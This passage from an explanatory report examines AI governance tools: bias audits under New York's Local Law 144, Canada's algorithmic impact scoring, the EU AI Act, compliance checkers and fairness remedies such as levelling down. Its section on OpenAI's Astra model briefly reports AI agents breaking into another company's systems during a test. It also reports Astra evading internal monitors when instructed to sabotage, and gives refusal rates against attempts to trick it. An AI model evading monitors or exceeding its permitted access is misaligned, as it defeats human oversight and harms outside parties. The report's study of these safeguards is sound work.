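The DNA laboratories also had to deal with software updates. New York City validated version 2.4 of STRmix and later version 2.7. When Palm Beach validated version 2.6.2, it did not run a new test of how consistent the results were across repeated runs, and suggested that its validation of version 2.4 and its other tests were sufficient. That may have been true if nothing relevant had changed between the versions, but the laboratory needed evidence for this, and Jin and colleagues cite this as an example of how little the standard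 demands. Standards also change. ASB 018 advises laboratories to review their older studies and add to them where necessary, but none of the three laboratories with studies from before 2020 had uploaded an updated report to the repository.

Repeating the whole assessment after every small change would be expensive, and a team that has to answer the same 142 questions every month will probably start copying its old answers. Repeating only the parts that a change could affect makes more sense. If the supplier of the hiring system updates the scoring model, the company can rerun the comparison between groups in minutes. It only needs to reconsider whether to score people at all if the system's purpose changes.

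A change of purpose is easier to miss, because the software may stay the same. Suppose that two years later the company has to cut jobs, and a manager runs employees' old CVs through the system to help decide whom to dismiss. The clean result for hiring is no evidence that the system is safe for this use, but no new version number would prompt anyone to check.

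## Rules that tie an assessment result to a required action

A company can complete a careful assessment, get an unwelcome result and do nothing about it. Some laws and company policies try to prevent this by stating in advance what the company must do if it gets such a result. Such a rule needs a threshold, a way to decide whether a result crosses it, and a required action. For example, the hiring company could adopt its own rule that a recruiter must read every CV the system rejects if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. With a ratio of 0.6, recruiters would have to read 748 CVs.

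The rule requires a specific action in response to a finding. Whoever wrote it chose both the 80% threshold and the remedy before seeing the company's figures, which makes the duty harder to argue away afterwards but also means they chose without knowing anything about this particular case.

### A law that mainly requires measurement

New York City has enforced *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) since July 2023. The law and its implementing rules bar employers from screening candidates with an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has conducted a "bias audit" of it within the past year.

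For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates what the city calls an "impact ratio", the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Both calculations compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with each other, and combinations such as Asian women with white men. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still report the group's size and rate.

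The employer must post a summary on its website before using the tool. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool's use and of the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

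New York City's Local Law 144 does not set a failing impact ratio. According to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". One example in the rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It scores 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with these figures could post them and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The employer might be violating federal, state or city laws against discrimination, but the city's consumer protection department, which enforces Local Law 144, refers discrimination complaints to the Commission on Human Rights.

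The published ratio can also be much closer to parity than the actual outcomes for applicants. Suppose the hiring company's software only scored CVs, and the company decided to forward the top 252. The auditor might then use the calculation for scoring tools, which compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If 300 of the 600 men and 200 of the 400 women did, the impact ratio would be 1.00, even though the company forwarded 30% of the men and 18% of the women.

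Pooled data can have a similar effect. An employer may rely on an audit that combines its data with those of other employers using the same tool. If four other companies with the same numbers of applicants each forwarded 30% of the men and 30% of the women, the combined ratio for all five companies would be 0.92.

The law does set one important threshold, for whether it applies at all. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion is therefore not covered, and the employer itself describes how much weight the score gets.

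### How many employers comply

For this reason, researchers have struggled to measure compliance. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They point out that the other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may have used no such tool or decided that theirs was not covered. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every audit that was public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these totals without knowing how many employers use tools that the law covers, though the totals look low for a city of New York's size.

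The latest official review of the city department's enforcement is an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases in the same material. If all of them were real, the department found at most about 6% of the cases.

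The department also relied on complaints and received very few, which was weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. And if an employer posts no notice, applicants may not know there is anything to complain about.

Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department did not consistently use the technical help available from another city office. Like DLA Piper's lawyers, they advise employers on compliance and so have some reason to stress the risk of penalties, but the figures are the Comptroller's. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations. WilmerHale, another law firm, expects more aggressive enforcement from the department in general (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

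Better enforcement would put more audits on websites, but it would not oblige the "culture fit" employer to change anything. An Illinois law that came into force on 1 January 2026 regulates the outcome instead. As Cunningham and Witt explain, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, requires notices but no audits, although courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

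### Canada's score and the duties attached to it

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire score to decide what its departments must do. A department must complete the questionnaire before it starts using an automated system for decisions about members of the public. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

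The risk answers add up to a raw impact score *R*, with a maximum of 169. Questions about the data can contribute up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people and the environment up to 52, so the makers of the tool gave the two areas almost equal influence. The mitigation answers add up to a score *M*, with a maximum of 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points has 15% deducted from its raw score:

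$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85R & \text{if } M \geq 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

The final score *S*, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, which determines the duties. The table lists some of the main duties.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
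| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human only | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human only | Treasury Board |

The duties in the table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024. The government has since amended it, so the details may differ. The 2026 page for the tool still describes peer review and human involvement as increasing with the level, and a peer review guide by the Government of Canada (2025) gives the same minimum of one expert for levels II and III.

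At every level, a department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the system, and give people any available means of challenging a decision. In the 2024 text, testing includes checking the data and the model for unintended bias, but the directive sets no threshold of disparity at which the department must stop.

To see how sensitive the level is, suppose a department builds a system to screen applications for a training grant. It has 87 risk points and 61 mitigation points. The mitigation score is 79.2% of the maximum, just too low for the deduction, so the final score is 87 out of 169, or 51.5%. That puts the system at Level III, so a human has to make every final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, has to approve it.

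If a single question about the data accounts for three of the 87 points, and the department gives the lowest-risk answer instead, the score falls to 84, or 49.7%. The system then drops to Level II, and both of those duties no longer apply. The three points are invented, but a change of that size is realistic, because one of the tool's six risk areas, the one about the decision itself, consists of a single question worth up to eight points.

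The mitigation threshold can have an even larger effect. If the department keeps its 87 risk points but earns one more mitigation point, it has 62, which is 80.5% of the maximum. The deduction then applies in full, and the final score falls to about 74, or 43.8%, the same reduction as removing 13 risk points. However, a system with 105 risk points would stay at Level III even with the deduction, so no number of mitigation points would relieve its department of those duties.

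The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has. It isn't cautious for questions about risk, because a department that never looked into the three-point question would end up at Level II, while one that investigated and found the risk would end up at Level III.

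Other parts of the process make these problems less serious. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, publishes the final results, and must be ready to provide evidence for its answers. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Carrying out the measures required at Level III doesn't lower the system to Level II, so those measures remain required.

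A high level means that the system could do a lot of damage if it went wrong, not that it has been found unfair. A carefully tested system may still belong at Level IV if it decides on disability benefits, and a badly biased one may belong at Level I if it sorts routine enquiries. Canada therefore requires more care where the stakes are higher, which a department can judge before it has results to measure. But the level provides almost no evidence of whether the system has a problem.

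### Duties that depend on what a system is for

The EU AI Act also bases its requirements on the stakes, but it mostly uses categories instead of scores. It bans some practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. It lists "high-risk" uses that are legal but come with heavy duties, and it requires disclosure for some other systems, such as chatbots. The Act imposes few or no duties for most remaining systems.

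The Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk. A supplier can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The hiring system would therefore be high-risk even if it treated men and women identically. Its supplier would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, design the system for human oversight, and assess whether it conforms to the Act before selling it.

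The Act does set a numerical threshold for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. If training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its developer. The number of operations is easy to calculate but only loosely related to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

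The original timetable set start dates of 2 February 2025 for the bans, 2 August 2025 for the duties covering general-purpose models, and 2 August 2026 for the duties covering listed high-risk uses, including hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Suppliers and employers therefore need the current amended text, not the 2024 version, to know which date applies to them.

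### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Several developers of the most advanced AI models have written rules for themselves, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that require safeguards when a model's measured capabilities reach a set level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

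In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached this level. Without waiting for confirmation, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements, and monitored the model for risky actions during training and testing.

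Canadian departments are instructed to record the lower risk when they don't know the answer, whereas OpenAI acted as though the higher risk might be real. OpenAI's approach will sometimes impose safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, but it gives developers much less reason to avoid finding out how risky a model is.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, escaped the browser's restrictions on web pages, and ran commands on the computer. It also turned an ordinary user account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control. OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks after AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, so the pause is not evidence of the Critical threshold's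 effect.

People could reasonably interpret some words in the threshold differently. For instance, OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many". Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard in one set of tests, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any rated Elite. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have emphasised the Elite result.

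Better outside evidence came in December from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is close to the second route to Critical, an attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching, so the model might do worse against a real company defending itself.

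The test supports the rating, but it can't show whether OpenAI's response to the rating was adequate. The institute ran it with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and published the results three months after OpenAI had released Astra. At release, the public evidence about the safeguards came mainly from OpenAI. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

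That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what refusal rate would be sufficient. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including software that looks for misuse and stricter limits on suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports less reassuring results. For example, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage.

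OpenAI's leadership can reject the safeguards its internal advisory group recommends, although a board committee oversees these decisions. The Michael Dukakis Institute praises how much OpenAI disclosed but objects that Critical is "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". The objection is stronger against the judgment that the safeguards were good enough than against the rating. The rating delayed a product, so OpenAI had a reason to avoid it, although a reputation for having the most capable model also benefits the company. The judgment about safeguards allowed the release to go ahead, and outsiders had the least evidence to check that judgment.

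### What a threshold gains and what it costs

The main benefit of a threshold is that people know the consequences in advance. A Canadian department can complete the questionnaire at the design stage, see that its system will probably be rated Level III, and budget for staff to make the final decisions. Without the rule, somebody would have to argue for those staff after the department had built the system, when they would look like an expensive obstacle.

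A definite rule is also easier to enforce, because an outsider can show that somebody broke it. If a department publishes a score of 52% and lets the system make final decisions, anyone who has read the directive can see the violation. It is much harder to show that a company has not "sufficiently minimised" a risk. But a definite rule still needs a competent enforcer. Checking whether an employer has posted the required figures is simple, yet New York's regulator apparently missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff found in the same documents.

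The most obvious drawback is that almost identical cases can fall on opposite sides of the line. In one of New York's examples of a bias audit, an employer selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their impact ratio is 0.789. If the law banned tools with a ratio below 0.8, this tool would be illegal. If the employer had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. These women also make up less than 2% of the applicants in the example, so the auditor could have left their ratio out.

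The exact position of any threshold is arbitrary, but a threshold is still useful if it is in a sensible region. A speed limit of 50 is useful even though 49 and 51 are about equally dangerous. The exact position matters more when more changes at the threshold. Canada could remove the jump at 80% by giving mitigation credit in proportion to the points earned, up to the same 15%. For the grant system with 87 risk points, the 62nd mitigation point would then lower the final score by about 0.1 percentage points instead of 7.7.

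A large jump also gives people a reason to aim for its favourable side. A department at 51% would gain a lot by revising one or two answers, and each revision might be defensible on its own. Because Canada publishes final results, researchers could look for signs of this, such as an unusual number of systems just below 51%, or many mitigation scores of 62 and very few of 61. Neither pattern would prove dishonesty. A department may have reached 62 by adding a real safeguard, which the credit is meant to encourage. Researchers would have to check whether departments had changed their systems or only their answers.

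New York's law avoids this problem for the impact ratio because no requirement depends on its value, but employers have a similar incentive when they describe how they use the tool. An employer that doesn't want to publish an audit can describe the score as one factor among several. If recruiters then follow the score nearly every time, the law has changed only the description of the process.

How accurate a threshold has to be depends on the action it triggers. Banning a tool whenever its ratio falls below 0.8 would require a lot of confidence in both the ratio and the cut-off. Investigating the tool at that point would require much less, because a false alarm would waste only some of the auditor's time. Under a rule requiring investigation, the hiring company with the ratio of 0.6 would have to find out whether its system was penalising career breaks and publish the answer, rather than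 publishing the ratio alone.

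## Why a finding does not settle the remedy

A rule can force the hiring company to investigate its 12-point gap, but the company still has to decide what to do about it. It needs to know the cause, the possible responses and their side effects, and who has the authority to act. It also has to judge which outcome would be fair.

### One gap, four possible causes

The gap could come from the training data, the label (the outcome that the system learned to predict), recruitment or the job criteria.

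| Possible cause | What the company might find | Response that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The system saw few examples of successful women and scores women less accurately | Collect more examples and retrain the system |
| Label | The system learned to predict whom past recruiters hired, and they favoured men | Use a different label, such as results from a work trial |
| Recruitment | The adverts reached many experienced men but few experienced women | Advertise in other places |
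| Job criteria | The system rewards something that the job doesn't require | Drop the criterion |

A remedy for the wrong cause can be useless or harmful. If past recruiters favoured men, for instance, training the system on more of their decisions would only make it reproduce their bias more precisely.

The company could narrow down the cause by sorting applicants by experience. Suppose 300 of the 600 men have at least five years' experience, but only 80 of the 400 women do. The system forwarded half of the experienced applicants and a tenth of the others, among both men and women. It therefore forwarded 150 + 30 = 180 men and 40 + 32 = 72 women, which are the original figures. Since the system treats men and women with similar experience alike, retraining it to remove a preference for men would probably achieve nothing.

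These figures could still have two different causes. If the job really needs five years' experience, the company should look at its recruitment. If a beginner could learn the job in six months, the system is excluding most of the women for no good reason, and the company should drop the criterion. Someone who knows the job has to decide which is true. If experience helps only slightly, that person also has to weigh a small gain in performance against the exclusion of many women.

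The choice of remedy also depends on its side effects. Having a recruiter read all 748 rejected CVs would take about 37 hours at three minutes each, and if the recruiters' own preferences caused the gap, they might reject the same women again. The manager may also lack the authority to make the best change. If the company bought the system, only the supplier can retrain it, though the company can change its adverts and job criteria or stop using the system.

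Not deploying the system is the best response if the company has no trustworthy label, or if it can't find the cause and wrongful rejections would do serious harm. But this may not be fair, because the recruiters whose decisions trained the system would go back to reading CVs. The company would need to compare the recruiters' decisions with the system's on the same applicants.

### Measuring the distance from an ideal

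Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that a measured gap doesn't show how to act. They start from a distinction in political philosophy. In the ideal approach, one describes a perfectly just world and tries to reduce the differences between it and the real one. In the non-ideal approach, one starts from an actual complaint, looks for its cause, and asks what people can do about it and who should do it.

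Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most research on fair algorithms is a small-scale version of the ideal approach. For example, a researcher decides that a fair system would select men and women at equal rates, measures how far a system is from that standard, and changes the algorithm to reduce the gap.

Checking only whether groups are treated equally can miss serious injustices. A judge who denied parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case, would treat all groups equally and still wrong many defendants.

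A finding can lead to a bad remedy. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an earlier experiment by Lipton and two colleagues on graduate admissions to a computer science programme. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their gender, so it favoured applicants whose other details made them look more likely to be women. This helped women applying to study human-computer interaction, a subfield with relatively many women already, but hurt women applying in machine learning, where women were scarcer. Similarly, a hiring system that had to equalise selection rates without knowing anyone's sex might start rewarding career breaks, which would help men who had taken one and penalise women who hadn't.

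A gap also doesn't show who should act. In the experience example, earlier employers may have kept women out of the jobs where they would have gained five years' experience. The hiring company didn't cause that, but it could still offer training to less experienced applicants. Whether it has a duty to do so is a moral question that can't be answered from the selection rates.

Fazelpour and Lipton likewise argue that a decision-maker who changes only a system's predictions can't remove every disparity, because the conflicts between fairness metrics arise from differences in the world that the predictions don't control. For Groups A and B, the difference was in the base rates, which training or better recruitment might bring closer together over several years.

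The logic of this argument is hard to dispute. It doesn't make metrics useless, and Fazelpour and Lipton describe many of them as useful diagnostics. Their alternative is weaker because it requires knowledge of how a disparity arose and how people would respond to a change, and it comes with no step-by-step procedure. A company could use "we don't yet understand the cause" as an excuse for doing nothing. But some steps make sense before anyone knows the cause. For example, the hiring company could ask people outside its recruitment team to mark a sample of rejected CVs, which would help to test the label and might rescue some good applicants.

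### Equality by making people worse off

A company can also close a gap without helping anyone. If the hiring system forwarded 108 men instead of 180, the selection rate would be 18% for both sexes. The system would pass any test based on selection rates, but no additional women would reach a recruiter. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down", a term from philosophy, and object to it when the loss to the better-off group does not benefit the other group.

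A loss to men isn't always levelling down in this sense. If recruiters have time to read only 252 CVs, equal rates would mean forwarding about 151 men and 101 women, so 29 places would go to women instead of men. If recruiters could read 300, the company could forward 48 more women and no fewer men. The possible remedies depend on the recruiters' time, which none of the metrics include.

Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it catches 60 of 100 future cases among Black patients and 80 of 100 among white patients. The hospital raises the figure for Black patients to 70 by flagging more uncertain cases, but going further would produce too many false alarms. It could equalise the figures by catching only 70 cases among white patients, but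 this would miss ten more cancers and benefit no one.

Software may do this because its developers usually want it to equalise a metric while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing the system's least certain decisions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Changing uncertain decisions in favour of the worse-off group and against the better-off group therefore closes the gap with less loss of accuracy than changing decisions only for the worse-off group.

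To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code from the quick-start guide of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit. They used a standard dataset for predicting income and let the model become more complex than in the guide, so that it could treat the groups differently. For all three metrics they tried, the software helped the worse-off group and lowered the better-off group's rate. They found the same pattern when they tested another toolkit, AI Fairness 360, on credit data. Both toolkits may have changed since.

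These results alone don't show that the losses were avoidable, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge. They tried requiring every group's selection rate to reach a set minimum instead. This raised women's rate as far as the standard method had, without lowering men's and with better accuracy. Raising women's rate to match men's was also possible but reduced accuracy more. This is good evidence that, at least on this dataset, women's gains did not require the losses men had under the standard method. The more detailed demonstrations used training data, so the results might be less clear for people not in that data.

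Minimum rates do not make the choice of remedy automatic, because someone has to set the minimum and pay for the extra interviews or cancer scans. The method also sets a separate cut-off for each group. Title VII forbids American employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women in employment-related tests, and this rule may well cover CV scores.

Levelling down can sometimes be justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast two American cases. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools instead of integrating them, and the Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. Benton County, Oregon, temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, in support of same-sex couples seeking the right to marry. Both measures treated everyone equally badly, but for opposite purposes. They think such a justification rarely applies to fairness software, because its users seldom choose levelling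 down or even know about it. Toolkits often report only the gap between groups, which hides whose rate fell. Reporting each group's rate before and after the change would show this with little extra work.

### Questionable methods in official guidance

People often choose a method because official guidance mentions it. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed 18 AI governance tools from governments and international bodies for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. They found that seven of the tools "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three kinds of method that researchers have criticised. Most of these methods measure or explain a system without fixing it. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* said that 38% of the tools included "faulty fixes", which is a stronger claim than the review supports.

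Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME samples at random, so it can give different explanations of the same decision. Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant. Even a correct explanation might not lead to a remedy. If the hiring company learned that a career break had lowered an applicant's score, deleting the break from the data might not help, because the system could infer it from employment dates.

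The third kind is software that builds in the 80% threshold from the American four-fifths rule and that people then use in other countries or outside hiring. Some of this software offers a remedy. AI Fairness 360, for example, includes a "Disparate Impact Remover", which draws on research that used the 80% threshold. A team that applies it assumes that changing the data is the right response, whether or not the data caused the problem.

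The seven tools vary widely in how much they rely on these methods. Chile's standard terms for buying AI mention LIME as a possible tool, and a report by the US Government Accountability Office counts because it gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance. Singapore's AI Verify software goes much further by including a SHAP plugin. The OECD's catalogue counts as one tool, although it contains 15 entries that use the criticised methods. Kaye and Dixon drew on existing research and did not test whether the seven tools had made any system worse. Their review therefore shows that some official guidance includes doubtful methods, but it does not show that 38% of the tools recommend remedies that fail.

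In a later series on how governments use such tools, the World Privacy Forum reports that officials in Chile were unsure how to weigh a supplier's price against discriminatory impacts when comparing bids. How to weigh them is a value judgement that a better explanation method wouldn't settle. Kaye also discusses further research on tools in use in the Privacy on the Ground podcast episode *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*.

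### What compliance checkers recommend

A law can settle some value questions in advance, which should make it easier to give definite instructions. Several organisations offer online checkers that use information about an AI system to report what the EU AI Act requires. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were publicly available, carried out an assessment, used the official text of the Act, and showed signs of popularity. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as a model's documentation.

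The researchers recorded which parts of the Act each checker covered.

| Part of the Act | Checkers that covered it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices; classification as high-risk | 10 each |
| Disclosure duties; classification of general-purpose models as a systemic risk | 9 each |
| Risk management; data governance; technical documentation; information for organisations that use the system; human oversight | 5 each |
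| Record-keeping; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 each |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights; registration | 3 each |

Most checkers could therefore help the hiring company learn that its system is high-risk, but fewer than half covered the duty to examine the training data. Six of the questionnaires choose each question based on earlier answers, and none of those six covered any of the seven detailed duties in the third and fourth rows. A short questionnaire can establish a system's purpose much more easily than whether its data are good. Two annotators coded the checkers and settled their disagreements by discussion, but the study doesn't report how often they disagreed.

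Tao and colleagues then ran six scenarios through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The scenarios were emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter, and a model used only for research. The reports from all eight checkers included obligations, but only four checkers identified the user's role. The omission is serious because the supplier of a hiring system and the employer that uses it have different duties.

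The study used two measures of how helpful the reports' language was. The first is the share of sentences that contain a hedge, a word or phrase that makes a statement uncertain or conditional. The software looked for 213 hedges. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained at least one, compared with 13% to 23% in collections of mostly scientific text. Tao and colleagues warn that these collections are not a fair baseline, because legal advice often depends on facts that a checker doesn't have. One report stated that "obligations on high risk AI systems may apply directly or indirectly". The word "may" is a smaller problem here than the failure to explain how the reader could find out. The checker with the highest rate, 92%, produced reports of only about three sentences, so a single word could change a report's score a lot.

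Removing the hedges would not necessarily improve the advice. The checker with the lowest rate, 0.34, classified all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers its use by law enforcement in public places. Its answer was definite but wrong for many private systems. One of the chatbots classified a system correctly when running on GPT-5 and incorrectly when running on GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

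The second measure is actionability, the extent to which a tool's output names steps its user can carry out. The researchers calculated the share of sentences in each report that contained a directive word, such as "must", "should" or "need", but gave no instruction, out of all sentences with such a word. The average across reports was 0.84. For all reports combined, the share was 168 of 220 sentences, or 0.76.

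How bad this result is depends largely on what counts as an instruction. "You need to follow these transparency obligations under Article 50, point 2" did not count, because it states a duty without a procedure. When Tao and colleagues counted statements of duty as actionable too, the average fell to 0.33 and the pooled figure to 0.15. The reports therefore mostly did prescribe something, but they gave general requirements such as "have human oversight" rather than specific steps such as "let this person reverse the system's decision before the applicant hears about it". For a checker offered only as a way to classify systems, general requirements may be enough.

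The measure also misses clear instructions that contain no directive word, such as "Compare the selection rates every month." Neither measure shows whether the advice is right, so a report that confidently told every employer to delete career breaks from its data would score well on both.

### Recommendations from an outside assessor

An assessor who can question the people involved has a better chance of finding a suitable remedy. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for outside experts, and one of its five requirements is that it produce concrete recommendations.

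The assessor interviews people in each role, from the organisation's leaders to the system's users and the people it affects, and collects data, code and documentation. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then grades both the team's process and its results on a four-level scale: Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. The criteria for the next level up become the recommendations. For example, a team that has considered how a system would fit into existing work, but has not secured agreement on this, is advised to do so. At the next assessment, the assessor checks whether the organisation has followed the advice. If it has not, the assessor looks for the obstacle and revises the advice.

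Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about an abandoned tool for tagging business documents. The firm's leaders had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool, still in testing, for allocating housing assistance. One user wanted concrete information about the tool's effects on people but had no way to get it.

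These findings suggest remedies that a metric could not. Nobody wanted the tagging tool, so better accuracy would not have saved it, but the firm might have avoided the expense by talking to users before building it. Kim and colleagues conclude that outside assessment may be most valuable at the start, when a team can still decide not to build the system.

The pilots are weak evidence that the recommendations work, and Kim and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. They ran their own process and collected no data, performance results or documentation, although the process calls for all three. They interviewed nobody who needed housing assistance. The first pilot wasn't an independent test, because they also used it to help design the grading scale. They left implementing the recommendations and tracking the effects for future work. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored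 by PwC, a firm that sells assurance services.

The recommendations are also based on general criteria. An assessor could tell the hiring company to test its system more thoroughly, but would still have to work out whether to change the label or drop a job criterion. One of the six experts Kim and colleagues consulted repeatedly called the framework too high-level. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment, so good advice may not reach the companies that need it most.

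### When detailed instructions are justified

A toolmaker can reasonably give a detailed instruction if the action makes sense whatever the cause. For example, any company that screens CVs should record each group's results before and after a change, and have somebody outside the recruitment team examine a sample of the rejections. Detail is also justified when the cause is well established. If a supplier has confirmed that its software misreads employment dates, "install the correction and rescore the affected applicants" is much better advice than "consider possible sources of bias". Where a law already specifies who must do what, a checker can help by turning the duty into a task for a named person.

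A detailed recommendation misleads when it rests on an unstated guess about the cause or an unstated choice about fairness. "Rebalance the training data until selection rates match" assumes that the data are at fault and that equal rates are the right goal, even though it sounds more useful than "find out why the rates differ". In the experience example, the company would change a system that already treated similarly experienced men and women alike, and it might never look at its adverts or job criteria.

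A company that equalises a metric might also advertise the result. Fazelpour and Lipton point to Pymetrics, a hiring platform that described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on one metric, equal selection rates. An instruction to equalise a metric makes such claims easier, because a company that follows it can present the equal numbers as proof that it solved the problem.

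A tool can avoid much of this, and still give detailed instructions, by making each instruction depend on evidence about the particular system. The hiring company could first compare men and women with similar experience. If the gap remained, it would have outsiders re-mark a sample of past decisions to see whether the label was biased. If the gap disappeared, the hiring manager would have to show that the job needs the experience, and the company would either drop the criterion or change its recruitment. The company should also decide at the start what evidence would make it stop using the system, before it has spent months trying to repair it.

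## Whether the tools change what developers do

A tool can give the hiring company the right instruction and still achieve nothing, because the team may ignore it or fill in the form after launch. Researchers therefore distinguish usability (how easily the intended users can apply a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the change its makers want).

Usability and effectiveness need different evidence. To test the usability of a bias checklist, a researcher could watch six members of the hiring team work through it and note where they get stuck. To test its effectiveness, the researcher also has to know what the team would have done without it. A team that compares men with women after reading the checklist may have been planning to do so anyway. The researcher therefore needs similar teams without the checklist for comparison, and a way to measure what changed in each team's systems.

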